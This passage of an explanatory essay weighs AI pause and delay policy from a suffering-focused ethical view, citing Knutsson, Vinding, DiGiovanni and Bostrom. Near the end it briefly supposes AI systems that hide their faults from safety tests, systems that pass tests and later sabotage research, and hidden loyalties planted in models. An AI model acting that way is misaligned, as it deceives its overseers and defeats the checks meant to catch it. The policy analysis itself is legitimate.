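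He applies the same reasoning to preventing extinction. He thinks there is strong reason to prevent involuntary extinction, as with any other mass death, but he doesn't count the happy people who would never exist as a separate loss. He concludes that measures against extinction should also reduce the risk of vast suffering, or at least not increase it. In the table, delay alone fails this condition because it raises the risk of misery from 0.90% to 0.91%. Combining delay with the direct measure meets the condition by lowering the risk to about 0.86%.

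Almost everything people do for the future, including having children, puts someone at risk without their consent, so a ban on such risks would forbid too much. Knutsson asks only that they have a strong justification, though he doesn't say exactly how strong. He also doubts that positive value exists. Readers who disagree can still accept his point about the drivers, and with it much of his case against gambling on utopia.

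### Why suffering-focused writers favour cooperation

Realistic attempts to cause extinction could increase suffering, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue, even though causing it, by force if necessary, may seem right if all that matters is reducing suffering. Knutsson's emphasis on consent also counts against killing people for the sake of a better total.

DiGiovanni wants people who promote suffering-focused ethics to promote caution too, because someone who tries to minimise suffering by following a flawed model of the world can easily increase it. Violence would also discredit the cause. Bostrom lists extremism among the ways a campaign for an AI pause could go wrong, because it could polarise opinion so much that institutions could no longer pass sensible safety rules.

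Cooperation also saves effort. If one group lobbies against settling space because of the possible suffering and another lobbies for it, their work may cancel out. The compromise described earlier, settling space without using workers who suffer, could give both groups more of what they want. Suffering-focused groups are small and would probably lose a contest, so they have more to gain from compromise.

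### What to do when even the direction is unknown

Vinding (2024), in *Thoughts on AI pause*, thinks nobody knows whether a realistic pause would increase or reduce vast suffering, and that most advocates of a pause are overconfident. A pause might help humans keep control of AI, but it is unclear whether human control would lead to less suffering. He cites Tomasik, who gives only a 52% probability that it would.

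If being right about this prevented 100 units of suffering and being wrong added 100, acting with a 52% chance of being right would prevent only 4 units on average. A smaller measure with a 70% chance of preventing 10 units, a 10% chance of adding 10 and otherwise no effect would prevent 6 on average. All these figures except the 52% are invented. Vinding reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. He doesn't oppose campaigning for a pause, but he expects more from safety work on the worst outcomes and from persuading people to take s-risks seriously.

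He also thinks preventing horrific futures under human control is roughly as urgent as preventing them under AI control. He gives little argument for treating the two as equal, but rough equality is a reasonable starting point, because people who controlled a superintelligence could use its power to act on as large a scale as an uncontrolled one would.

When we don't know whether speeding up AI would raise or lower the risk, targeted measures have the advantage of changing fewer things. DiGiovanni adds that we don't have to predict a billion years of consequences if some lasting state is likely to form soon. We only need to judge which lasting states are worse and what makes them more likely. That is still difficult, and a targeted measure does nothing if it's based on a wrong model of the danger. It therefore makes sense to support a few broad measures as well.

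Another sensible rule is to keep options open. Some philosophers argue that preventing extinction does this best, because survivors can think further about what matters. DiGiovanni answers that survival preserves options only if people can still act on what they learn. They may be unable to after a permanent loss of control, or once space settlements are too far apart to coordinate. A government should therefore avoid steps it cannot reverse, whether they speed AI up or delay it. It could give a pause an end date that only a new vote can extend, and refuse to put AI in sole command of the army.

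Policymakers should also decide in advance what evidence would change their choice. Bostrom models a developer who thinks a finished system's risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. The system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its risk. If we ignore any safety work done in the meantime, passing one test lowers the average to about 20%, passing two lowers it to about 12%, and failing the first raises it to about 80%. Even crude tests can be very informative, unless the system has learned to hide its faults.

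No such test exists for long misery, but some evidence would still bear on it. If outside auditors could reliably find hidden loyalties that developers had planted in test models, delay would be less necessary as a protection against coups. The case for delay would be stronger if systems that passed safety tests later sabotaged research, or if one group was pulling far ahead in secret. Signs that a government was using existing AI to make its rule permanent would count against waiting, unless more advanced AI would help that government even more. Good evidence that AI systems can suffer would be a reason to limit the number of copies immediately, whatever the pace of development.
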